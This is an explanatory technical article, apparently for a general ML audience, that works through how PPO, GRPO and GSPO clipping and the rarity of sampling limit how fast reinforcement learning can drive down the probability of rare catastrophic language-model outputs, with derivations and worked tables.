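# Clipped updates and rare sampling as limits on suppressing rare catastrophic outputs

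## How reinforcement learning lowers the probability of an output

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and the training program changes the model's parameters to make outputs with good scores more probable and outputs with bad scores less probable. Developers of language models use it after training the model on large amounts of text, partly to improve its reasoning and partly to stop it from writing unwanted text. Because the model learns from its own outputs, training includes very few examples of a fault that appears once in a million answers, and some faults that rare would be catastrophic.

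Clipping and rare sampling could hold training back in such a case. Clipping is a rule in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the dominant reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, that restrains how far one batch of training data can change the probability of an output. Rare sampling means that the output seldom appears in a batch.

### Tokens, completions and the softmax

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever text has followed it so far, the model computes one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, written z, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

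```
π(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)
```

Here π(v) is the probability that token v comes next, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws a token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. A *completion* is the whole text that results from one prompt. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write as

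```
π(y | x) = π(y₁ | s₁) · π(y₂ | s₂) · … · π(y_T | s_T)
```

where x is the prompt, y the completion, and s_t the prompt together with the tokens before position t. The language model seen in this way, as a probability distribution over completions given a prompt, is the *policy*.

A completion's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so almost any long completion is improbable. Two hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ (own arithmetic). The same dangerous content can also be worded in many ways, so the probability of one exact text is a poor measure of danger. A more useful measure is p, the total probability of a defined set of outputs that must not occur, on a stated distribution of prompts. Any output in that set is a *harmful completion*. The value of p depends on the prompts, and might be 10⁻⁶ on ordinary customer questions but far higher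 on prompts written to provoke the behaviour.

Training cannot bring p to exactly zero. The softmax uses the exponential function, which is always positive, so every token gets some probability however low its logit (ignoring numerical rounding). *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) treats this as a limitation and proposes a replacement function that can return true zeros. *Reconciling the Discrete-Continuous Divide* (2021) notes that lowering the "temperature", a common sampling setting, makes the distribution more peaked but never sparse, meaning that no token's probability reaches zero. For a token that is already rare, each tenfold cut in probability requires its logit to drop by about 2.3 relative to the others, and zero would require an infinite drop. Driving a harmful completion "toward zero" therefore has to mean getting p below some chosen target, q.

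Some decoding methods can still set a token's probability to exactly zero during generation. Top-k decoding keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, while top-p decoding keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95. Both set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. This truncation does not change the model itself, so anyone who runs the model without it can sample the discarded tokens again. Truncation also does not reliably remove rare completions. Six tokens with a probability of 0.1 each make a sequence with probability 10⁻⁶, but top-k decoding with k = 20 keeps all six, since at most ten tokens can have a probability of 0.1 or more at each step.

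### One round of training

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO as a loop that alternates between sampling and optimizing. For a language model, one pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The current policy generates completions for them, N in all.
3. A scoring rule gives each completion a reward. The rule may be a second model trained on human preferences, or an automatic check of the answer.
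4. The program converts rewards into advantages.
5. The program takes one or more gradient steps, which are small changes to the parameters, and then returns to the first step with the changed policy.

An *update* means all the gradient steps on one batch. For example, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 64 completions for each mathematics question, used a training batch size of 1,024, and changed the policy once after each round of sampling.

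The *advantage*, written A, is how far a sampled output's score is above or below a baseline, which is roughly the expected score on that prompt. An answer of average quality has an advantage near zero, even if its raw reward is high. A harmful completion has a negative advantage if the scoring rule detects the harm.

Step 5 rests on the policy gradient, which Schulman and colleagues give in this form:

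```
g = average over sampled tokens of  A · ∇ log π(a | s)
```

Here a is a token that the policy sampled, and s is the text before it. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space in which the probability of a rises fastest. For each token in the batch, the update moves the parameters to make that token more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

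The average includes only sampled tokens, so a completion that the policy did not produce in this batch has no term in the sum, no reward and no advantage. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training directly reduces the probability of a low-reward sequence only if the policy samples it. A *sighting* is one appearance of a harmful completion among the training samples.

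This would not be a problem with infinitely many samples, because the average would include every completion in proportion to its probability, and harmful completions would contribute their small share p each time. A finite batch of N samples usually contains no harmful completion, but occasionally it contains one, which then counts for 1/N of the batch rather than p.

It is possible to follow a single step by hand. In the simplest case, where each position in the text has its own separate logits, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, give the change in the logits after the policy samples token a:

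```
change in z  =  η · A · (e_a − π)
```

Here η is the step size, and e_a is a vector with a one in the place of token a and zeros elsewhere. When the advantage is negative, token a's logit falls by η|A|(1 − π(a)), and every other logit rises in proportion to that token's own probability. As an example, a vocabulary has three tokens: a common one with probability 0.900, a less common one with 0.099 and a harmful one with 0.001. The table shows what happens to the harmful token when η = 0.1 (own arithmetic).

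| Token the policy sampled | Advantage | Harmful token's probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | −1 | 0.00083 |
| Common | +1 | 0.00099 |
| Less common | +1 | 0.00107 |

When the policy samples the harmful token, the update lowers that token's probability by about 17%. Sampling another token also changes the harmful token's probability, because probabilities must sum to one, but the change can go in either direction. Rewarding the common token lowers the harmful token's probability by about 0.8%, and rewarding the less common one raises it by about 7%. These two effects nearly cancel when weighted by how often the policy samples each of the two tokens.

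That calculation leaves out generalization. All positions in a neural network share the same parameters, so a step that makes one text less probable can also make similar texts less probable. Zhao and colleagues list this generalization and increases in the probability of other outputs as the indirect ways an unsampled sequence can lose probability. Neither is guaranteed, and the arithmetic of the two limits initially leaves both out.

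It also assumes exact sampling, meaning that the policy generates its training samples at temperature one and without truncation. Practice varies. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, recommends truncation during reinforcement learning because it avoids sampling extremely improbable tokens, which would then become targets of optimization. The company records which tokens the truncation kept and applies the same restriction to the policy during the gradient steps. This makes sense for the quality of ordinary answers, but if a harmful completion needs a token that truncation discards, training will never sample that completion, however many samples it draws. The model may still produce the token for a user who samples without truncation. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes experiments that switched truncation off in training so that samples could come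 from the full vocabulary. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed current training software and published recipes, mention one framework, ROLL, that keeps at most 50 tokens per step and cuts off at a top-p threshold of 0.7.

### The probability ratio and the clipped objective

Generating completions takes a lot of compute, which is a reason to take several gradient steps on each batch. Schulman and colleagues found that doing this with the plain policy gradient often led to "destructively large policy updates". After the first step, the policy differs from the one that produced the samples, and the further it moves, the less the samples reflect its current behaviour.

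PPO keeps track of the movement with the *probability ratio*, which is a token's probability under the policy being trained, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the sample:

```
r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)
```

At the start of an update the two policies are the same and r = 1. A ratio of 0.9 means that the token has lost a tenth of its probability since the program drew the sample. The clipped objective, which the gradient steps try to maximize, is then

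```
L = average over sampled tokens of  min( r · A,  clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )
```

The function clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) returns r if r is between the two bounds, and the nearer bound otherwise, so ε sets how far r can move from 1 before it is clipped. A is the advantage, as before. Taking the minimum keeps the less favourable of the two products.

For example, if a token has A = −1 and ε = 0.2, both products are −0.9 at r = 0.9. Lowering r further would improve the objective, so the gradient keeps pushing the token's probability down. At r = 0.7, the products are −0.7 and −0.8. The minimum is −0.8, which doesn't change with small changes in r, so the token no longer contributes any gradient. If other changes in the network have raised the token's ratio to r = 1.5, the products are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped −1.5, so the full gradient still pushes the probability down. *Clipping*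 thus removes the gradient on a sampled token once its ratio has moved past 1 − ε or 1 + ε in the direction that the advantage favours.

Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, when every probability ratio is still one. In later steps, it removes the incentive to push a ratio beyond the clipping range but doesn't stop the ratio from moving there. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that clipping is neither a hard trust region (a fixed limit on how far the policy may move) nor a safety guarantee, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) makes the same point about language models. Both limitations of clipping affect how much probability a harmful token can lose in one update.

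The usual value ε = 0.2 comes from the original experiments. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. Without clipping or any other penalty it was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. These tests compared average performance on robot control and did not measure the suppression of rare outputs. Qi and colleagues still cite 0.2 as a typical setting for language models.

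Many language-model developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced. It keeps PPO's ratio and clipping rule but computes the advantage differently. PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to supply the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of completions for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each completion's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO runs often draw many more samples per prompt because a completion's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

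Dividing by the standard deviation greatly increases the size of a rare failure's advantage. If 63 completions in a group of 64 earn a reward of 1 and one harmful completion earns 0, the harmful one has an advantage of about −7.9 and each of the others about +0.13 (own arithmetic). *DeepSeek-V3.2* leaves out this division, which would make the harmful completion's advantage about −0.98. If all 64 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. GRPO can therefore give more weight to a harmful completion when one is sampled, but it gets no signal about the harmful set from a group that contains no harmful completions.

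### Small probabilities and the question of limits

If a model produces a harmful output with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per use, a billion uses give about a thousand harmful events. Zhao and colleagues likewise motivate their work by noting that deployment may involve billions of queries. How low the target probability q has to be depends on the number of uses and on how bad a single event would be. To expect fewer than one event in a billion uses, q must be below 10⁻⁹. For a 99% chance of no event, q must be about 10⁻¹¹, if the uses are independent and the prompts resemble those used to measure p (own arithmetic). To reach that second target from 10⁻⁶, training must divide p by a hundred thousand.

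In the simplest model, the probability p of a harmful completion falls only when training samples one, and each such sample divides p by some factor. Clipping affects the size of that factor, and rarity affects the wait between harmful samples. At p = 10⁻⁶ with 1,024 completions per batch, that wait is already about a thousand updates. The best place to direct effort depends on whether progress is limited by the size of these updates or the wait between them, because a looser clipping rule does nothing in batches that contain no harmful completion.

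## How far one clipped update can lower a probability

For a harmful completion, which has a negative advantage, the clipped objective takes a simpler form. Multiplying two ratios by a negative number reverses their order, so the smaller product always comes from the larger ratio. For one sampled token, the objective becomes

```
L = A · max(r, 1 − ε)      when A < 0
```

The upper bound 1 + ε drops out, because r is the larger of the two ratios whenever it exceeds that bound. The gradient has two cases:

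```
∇L = A · r · ∇ log π(a | s)      if r > 1 − ε
∇L = 0                           if r < 1 − ε
```

The factor r weakens the downward push only slightly as it falls from 1 to the floor at 1 − ε, which is 0.8 if ε = 0.2. If the token stops there, ε alone determines what fraction of its probability it can lose in one update.

### The number of updates

Suppose that every update contains a sighting, that the update lowers the harmful token to the floor and stops exactly there, and that the total probability p falls in the same proportion as the token. Each update then divides p by the suppression factor F = 1/(1 − ε), which is 1.25 for ε = 0.2. After n updates,

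```
p_n = p₀ · (1 − ε)ⁿ
```

where p₀ is the starting probability. Setting p_n equal to the target q and taking logarithms gives

```
n = ln(p₀ / q) / −ln(1 − ε)
```

rounded up to a whole number. The table applies this to the three values of ε that Schulman and colleagues tested (own arithmetic).

| ε | F | Updates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ | Updates from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 66 | 153 |
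| 0.2 | 1.25 | 31 | 73 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 20 | 46 |

These numbers are small for a training run, but they count only updates in which the catastrophic output was sampled. With ε = 0.2, each tenfold reduction takes about 10.3 such updates, whatever the starting value of p.

The probability declines geometrically, so it never reaches zero. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same limit as an absolute amount. With a fixed ratio bound, a token can lose at most ε times its old probability in one update. If ε = 0.2, a token with probability 10⁻² can lose 2 × 10⁻³, while a token at 10⁻⁸ can lose only 2 × 10⁻⁹. *BandPO* is mainly about the opposite case, a rare but useful token that training should make more common. At the same ε, a token at 0.08 can rise by only 0.016 before clipping removes its gradient. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, addresses this by raising the upper bound to 1.28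 while leaving the lower bound at 0.8. The upper bound has no effect when the advantage is negative, so F is still 1.25 under DAPO.

### Updates in which clipping never acts

The count of 31 assumes that the update reaches the floor and stops there. PPO guarantees neither, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. Clipping doesn't affect the first gradient step, so the size of that step depends only on the learning rate and how steep the objective is. The step can therefore end arbitrarily far outside the clipping range.

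Clipping has no effect when training takes only one gradient step per batch, which is a common setup. *It's Not You, It's Clipping* (Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman, 2026) reports that some implementations of GRPO, including Hugging Face's, make a single pass over the data by default. The paper uses this setting as its unclipped comparison because the ratio stays at one and the method reduces to a plain policy gradient. *DeepSeekMath* similarly updates the policy only once after each round of sampling.

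Larger training runs often split the batch into several minibatches and take a gradient step on each, which *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as standard practice. Even then, if training passes over the data once, each completion contributes to only one step. A harmful completion in the first minibatch has a ratio of one at that step. In the fourth minibatch, its ratio reflects three earlier steps on other completions, and clipping removes its gradient only if those steps have already lowered the token's probability by more than a fifth. Training doesn't use the completion again after its own step, so there is no later update for clipping to block. The floor therefore stops the decrease only if training uses the same completion repeatedly.

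A single step can easily take a probability below the clipping floor. In the three-token example from the previous section, a step of size η = 0.1 with an advantage of −1 lowered the harmful token's probability from 0.001 to 0.00083, just above the floor of 0.0008. GRPO can give a lone failure in a group of 64 an advantage of about −7.9, and with that advantage the same step size lowers the probability to about 0.00023, a suppression factor of 4.3 (own arithmetic).

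The step can also be too small to reach the clipping limit. One harmful completion among 1,024 has a weight of 1/1,024 in the gradient. GRPO also averages over the tokens within each completion, so a single token in a 100-token completion has about 1/100,000 of the total weight (own arithmetic). A learning rate that suits ordinary answers may leave such a token's ratio well above 0.8 at the end of the update. Clipping then has no effect on the token, and reaching the target takes more than 31 sightings.

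The ratio may also not start at one, because many systems generate completions with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. Qi and colleagues, who propose bounding the divergence between the two policies instead of the ratio, found that this mismatch makes the ratio highly volatile for low-probability tokens. For instance, the sampling software might compute a probability of 10⁻⁵ for a harmful token and the training software 7 × 10⁻⁶. The ratio then starts at 0.7, already below the floor, so clipping removes the token's gradient before the first training step. If the ratio instead starts at 1.4, the token can lose 43% of its probability before the ratio reaches the floor (own arithmetic). Zheng and colleagues note that developers typically recompute the old probabilities with the training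 software, which brings the starting ratio back to one.

### Ratios that go past the floor

When training does take several steps on the same completions, clipping begins to act, but a token's probability can keep changing after its own gradient has become zero. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He et al., 2019) proves a condition under which this happens. A token whose ratio is below the clipping floor contributes nothing to the gradient, but the rest of the batch still does. If the direction that improves the overall objective also lowers this token's ratio, any sufficiently small step in that direction moves the ratio further from one. In the paper's check of a million samples from standard control tasks, the condition held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task.

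One cause they suggest is that different samples often have similar gradients. This seems likely within a single harmful completion, because GRPO gives all of its tokens the same negative advantage. Updates from tokens still above the floor can change shared parameters in ways that further lower the probabilities of tokens already below it.

Momentum is another cause. Many optimizers follow a running average of recent gradients instead of just the latest one. If the average keeps 90% of its previous value each step, a gradient has only a tenth of its total effect in the step where it arises, and the rest comes later (own arithmetic). A harmful token's probability can therefore keep falling after clipping has removed its gradient, even in later batches that contain no sighting.

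Other samples can also push a token's probability back up. Once its ratio rises above the floor, the token's own gradient returns and pushes it down again. So clipping resists a recovery but doesn't prevent a further fall. This depends on the minimum in PPO's objective. Without the minimum, a sample also loses its gradient when its ratio has moved out of range in the wrong direction, so a harmful token whose probability had accidentally risen by more than 20% would stay there unless other samples brought it down. Wang and colleagues tested a version without the minimum, and it failed on every task.

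Measured violations of the clipping range are large. Wang and colleagues trained PPO with ε = 0.2, which sets an upper bound of 1.2 on the ratio, on six simulated robotics tasks. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on all six tasks, and on three of them more than 30% of the ratios were outside the clipping range at the end of an update. Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot and found that the largest ratio consistently exceeded the bound. The average KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, stayed small in the same runs, so the policy as a whole changed little even though the probabilities of some actions changed a lot.

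The two groups disagree about how much clipping matters. When Wang and colleagues widened the range to ε = 0.6 or removed clipping, the ratios grew much larger and training failed on all tasks. Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO without clipping scored lower than standard PPO on a walking task (2,867 versus 3,292) but higher on the humanoid task (831 versus 806). The results probably differ because Engstrom and colleagues tuned the other settings for the unclipped version, such as the learning rate and a limit on the size of the gradient. Those settings can limit changes to the policy when clipping does not, so removing the clip does not guarantee that a harmful token's probability will fall faster.

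Neither experiment measured the suppression of rare outputs. The robots chose continuous movements, not tokens from a vocabulary, and the largest ratios were for actions that became more probable. The results are good evidence that 1 − ε is not a hard floor, but they do not show how far below it the ratio for a rare harmful token usually falls. If each update ended at a ratio of 0.5 instead of 0.8, lowering a probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would take 10 updates instead of 31 (own arithmetic).

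*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to monitor an approximate KL divergence during training, because the policy can move destructively even with clipping. Wang and colleagues made the bound stricter by adding a "rollback", which reverses the slope of the objective outside the clipping range so that the gradient pulls the ratio back. This reduced the share of ratios outside the range, and they proved that the best solution of the modified objective stays within the range if the rollback is strong enough. Whenever an update had lowered a harmful token's probability by more than a fifth, a rollback would raise it again. Removing this overshoot would slow suppression and make F = 1.25 a more accurate description of training.

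### From one token to a set of completions

PPO and GRPO clip each token separately, but p is the total probability of a set of whole completions. If a harmful completion has 100 tokens and one update multiplies each token's probability by 0.8, the probability of that exact text is multiplied by 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A thousandfold reduction takes 31 updates for a single token, but one update would achieve it for a completion in which 31 tokens reach the 0.8 floor (own arithmetic).

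However, the same harmful content can have many wordings. Suppose that a model almost always refuses a request, and that every harmful answer has to begin with one unlikely token, which serves as a gateway. The gateway token has probability g = 10⁻⁶. In the sampled answer, 99 more tokens follow, each with probability a. Whenever the model departs from the sampled wording, it still produces a harmful answer with probability h. The total probability of the harmful set is then

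```
p = g · [ a⁹⁹ + (1 − a⁹⁹) · h ]
```

The term a⁹⁹ is the probability that, after the gateway, the model repeats the sampled wording to the end, and the other term covers all other wordings. An update that lowers every sampled token's probability to the clipping floor changes g to 0.8g and a to 0.8a. The table shows the suppression factor for the whole set (own arithmetic). The calculation assumes that the update does not change the model's behavior once it departs from the sampled wording, so it leaves out generalization.

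| Chance h that another wording is still harmful | F if each later token has probability 0.9 | F if each later token has probability 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 1.25 | 113 |
| 0 | 4.9 × 10⁹ | 4.9 × 10⁹ |

With h = 1, every answer that passes the gateway is harmful. Lowering a later token from 0.9 to 0.72 raises the combined probability of its alternatives from 0.1 to 0.28, and these all lead to paraphrases. The probability of the exact text therefore falls almost to zero, while the total probability of harmful answers falls by only a fifth, the same proportion as the gateway token's.

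The middle column stays at 1.25 even if most other wordings are harmless. With a probability of 0.9 per token, the sampled text makes up only about 3 in 100,000 of the answers that follow the gateway, so removing it hardly changes the total. The later tokens matter much more if the model produces nearly the same text every time, as with a memorized password or a fixed command. Preventing the model from using the sampled wording then often stops it from producing the harmful content at all.

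F also depends on the number of gateways. If every harmful completion has to pass through m separate unlikely tokens, one update can lower each of them to the floor, and F becomes 1.25 to the power m. With three such tokens, F is about 1.95. But if a harmful answer can begin in ten equally likely ways, a sighting of one lowers only that tenth of the set's probability by a fifth. F is then about 1.02, and a thousandfold reduction takes about 310 sightings even if they are spread evenly over the ten beginnings (own arithmetic). So 1.25 is a reasonable reference for a set with a single gateway, but it can be too high or too low for other sets.

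### Clipping the whole completion

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues developed at the Chinese company Alibaba for its Qwen models, applies clipping to the completion as a whole. They argue that the unit of clipping should match the unit of reward, and a language model usually gets one reward for the entire answer. GSPO uses the ratio

```
s = ( π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/T)
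```

where T is the number of tokens in completion y. The exponent 1/T makes s the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without it, changes in a few tokens could cause large swings in the ratio, and completions of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) likewise describes the exponent as a way to offset the exponential growth of ratios between whole sequences.

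An average over many tokens varies much less than a single token's ratio, so GSPO needs a much narrower clipping range. In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues clipped s at 0.0003 below one and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) derives that the gradient is again zero for a negative advantage once s is below the lower bound. In GSPO, however, all tokens in the completion lose their gradient together.

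At the floor s = 0.9997, the completion's probability has been multiplied by 0.9997^T, so the size of the drop depends strongly on the completion's length T (own arithmetic).

| Tokens in the completion | Remaining share of its probability at the floor | F for this exact completion | Updates for a thousandfold reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 231 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 1.35 | 24 |
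| 10,000 | 0.05 | 20 | 3 |

For a short harmful answer, this is a far tighter limit than clipping each token at 0.8. The same narrow range still allows a large change in a long answer, because thousands of tiny reductions multiply.

When a set of paraphrases lies behind one gateway token, how far one update can lower the set's probability depends on how the update divides the reduction among the tokens. In a 100-token completion, if only the gateway token changes, its probability can fall to 0.97 of its old value before s reaches the floor. If all tokens fall equally, the gateway loses only 0.03% per update, and a thousandfold reduction takes about 23,000 updates instead of 31 (own arithmetic). The gateway can fall by more than 3% if other tokens in the completion become more probable in the same update, because s is only an average over the tokens.

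These floors are no more binding than PPO's. The ratio s also starts at one, so clipping cannot affect the first step, and a range this narrow is easy to overshoot. Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet trained more efficiently on mathematics and programming tasks. They interpret this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that the benefit comes from the clipping itself. Its experiment kept GSPO's clipping rule but stopped weighting the gradient by s, and the learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* warns that such conservative thresholds may restrict updates too much and slow learning.

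More frequent clipping may be worthwhile for ordinary answers, because a batch contains many of them and losing some makes little difference. A rare harmful completion has no such substitutes. Zheng and colleagues split each batch into four minibatches, so training takes three gradient steps on other answers before it reaches the last minibatch. If the harmful completion is in that minibatch and the earlier steps lower its token probabilities by an average of just over 0.03%, GSPO removes its entire gradient before training has used it once.

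## How long suppression takes when the output is rarely sampled

At the clipping floor of 0.8, a thousandfold reduction in p takes 31 updates that contain a sighting. The length of the whole run also depends on how many updates pass without one. If the N completions in a batch are independent, all of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one sighting is

```
P(sighting) = 1 − (1 − p)^N  ≈  N · p      when N · p is much smaller than 1
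```

For p = 10⁻⁶ and a batch of 512, that is about one batch in 2,000 (own arithmetic).

### Adding up the waits

A simple model gives the total, assuming that samples are independent, that the scoring rule detects every harmful completion, that each one sampled reduces p by the same factor F, and that nothing else changes p. The last assumption leaves out generalization.

When each completion is harmful with probability p, the first sighting comes after 1/p completions on average. Training therefore waits 1/p₀ completions for the first sighting, which lowers p to p₀/F. The second wait is then F times as long, the third F² times as long, and so on. The expected number of completions for k sightings is

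```
M = 1/p₀ + F/p₀ + F²/p₀ + … + F^(k−1)/p₀
  = (F^k − 1) / ( (F − 1) · p₀ )
```

The probability reaches the target q when F^k = p₀/q. Substituting this gives

```
M = (1/q − 1/p₀) / (F − 1)
```

If q is far below p₀, 1/p₀ hardly matters, and with F = 1.25 the total is about 4/q completions. Lowering p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ takes about 4 billion completions, or 7.8 million updates with 512 completions each. The output appears in only 31 of those updates (own arithmetic).

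Most of the time goes into the last few sightings. The wait for the first sighting averages a million completions, and the wait for the thirty-first averages about 800 million. The final tenfold reduction, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹, takes 90% of the total. The total also varies by chance between runs, because a few very long waits make up most of it. Its standard deviation is about a third of the mean, so one run might need 3 billion completions and another 5 billion (own arithmetic).

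Even tiny changes to p from other causes would make these numbers wrong. On average, about 250,000 updates pass between sightings. If each of these updates lowered p by one part in a million as a side effect, together they would lower it more than the 31 sightings do. If each raised p by one part in a million, the decline would stop at about 9 × 10⁻⁹, where the sightings would just offset the rise (own arithmetic). The model therefore covers only direct suppression and does not predict how a real network would behave over millions of updates.

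### The crossover near 1/N

The formula for M counts each sighting separately, which is right when a batch rarely contains more than one. If p is large, a batch may contain dozens. Clipping compares them all with the same old policy, so if the update stops at the floor, fifty sightings of a token lower its probability no further than one does. It then makes more sense to count updates. At a given p, the expected wait for an update with at least one sighting is 1/(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) updates. The table adds up these waits for N = 512 and F = 1.25 (own arithmetic).

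| Reduction in p | Chance of a sighting per batch at the start | Expected updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻¹ to 10⁻² | nearly 100% | 10 |
| 10⁻² to 10⁻³ | 99% | 14 |
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ | 40% | 76 |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ | 5% | 710 |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.5% | 7,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.05% | 70,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.005% | 700,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 0.0005% | 7,000,000 |

The rate of decline changes near p = 1/N, about 0.002 here, where 63% of batches contain the output at least once. Above that point, almost every update lowers p by a fifth, so p falls exponentially. Well below it, each tenfold reduction takes ten times as many updates as the previous one. In that range, p after M completions is roughly 1/((F − 1)M), or 4/M at the clipping floor, so halving p again requires doubling the total number of completions.

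Zhao and colleagues describe the same feedback, in which low-reward outputs receive fewer direct updates as training makes them rarer. In their toy experiment, the decline is fast at first and then levels off.

A larger batch lowers the crossover. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) used 512 prompts with 16 completions each, so N = 8,192 and the crossover is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The lower clipping bound was still 0.8. Reducing the probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would then take about 490,000 updates instead of 7.8 million, but still 4 billion completions (own arithmetic). Below the crossover, a larger batch reduces the number of updates but not the amount of sampling. Above it, the extra completions do little to speed up suppression.

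Drawing several completions per prompt can also break the assumption of independence. Suppose one prompt in a million always leads to a harmful answer and all other prompts never do. Then p is still 10⁻⁶, but a batch of 512 prompts with 16 completions each has 512 chances to include the dangerous prompt, not 8,192. Batches with a harmful completion become 16 times rarer, and each has 16 harmful completions instead of one. GRPO then provides no training signal from those completions, because all 16 in the group earn the same low reward.

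### What a larger suppression factor achieves

The next table again goes from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ with batches of 512, but changes F (own arithmetic).

| F | Sightings needed | Completions needed | Updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 695 | 100 billion | 195 million |
| 1.11 (ε = 0.1) | 66 | 9 billion | 17.6 million |
| 1.25 (ε = 0.2) | 31 | 4 billion | 7.8 million |
| 1.43 (ε = 0.3) | 20 | 2.3 billion | 4.6 million |
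| 2 | 10 | 1 billion | 2 million |
| 10 | 3 | 110 million | 220,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 million | 2,000 |

With F = 2, the total is about 1/q. With F = 1,000, sampling the output once is enough, so the total is the wait for that sample, 1/p₀.

In every row, more than 99.9% of the updates contain no sighting, so nearly all of the time is spent waiting for one. F determines how many waits there are and how long the later ones become, so the effects of the two limits multiply. For a target far below the starting probability, M is about 1/q times 1/(F − 1). Making F − 1 ten times as large therefore reduces sampling as much as making sightings ten times as frequent.

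However, a larger F cannot reduce the average number of completions needed below 1/p₀, because even an update that removed the harmful output completely could happen only after the output had been sampled once. For an output that starts at a probability of 10⁻⁹, that first sample takes a billion completions on average, regardless of ε or any other setting of the update.

### When the step size sets the pace

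F reaches 1.25 only if the gradient steps are large enough to bring the token's ratio down to the floor. One harmful completion has a weight of only 1/N in the batch, so it may lower the ratio far less than that. A softmax with two outputs is the simplest case in which F can be calculated from the learning rate.

Suppose that a model can produce either a harmful output, with probability p, or an acceptable one, with probability 1 − p. The acceptable output's reward is higher by Δ. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyze problems of this kind using the exact gradient, which averages over all possible outputs instead of a sample. For each output a, the gradient with respect to its logit is

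```
π(a) · ( r(a) − average reward )
```

where r(a) is the reward of output a. The average reward is pΔ below the acceptable output's reward, so the harmful output's reward is (1 − p)Δ below the average. With learning rate η, one step lowers the harmful logit by ηΔp(1 − p) and raises the acceptable one by the same amount. The gap between them changes by twice that. In a two-output softmax, p changes by p(1 − p) times any small change in the gap. Multiplying these gives the rate of change per update, with one gradient step in each:

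```
dp/dt = −2ηΔ · p² · (1 − p)²
```

When p is small, the last factor is close to one, and the solution is

```
1/p(t) = 1/p₀ + 2ηΔ · t
```

After many updates, p is about 1/(2ηΔt), so it again falls in inverse proportion to the length of training. The rate at which p falls contains two factors of p. One appears because the harmful output makes up only a share p of the average. The softmax adds the other, because lowering a rare output's logit by a fixed amount removes a fixed fraction of its probability.

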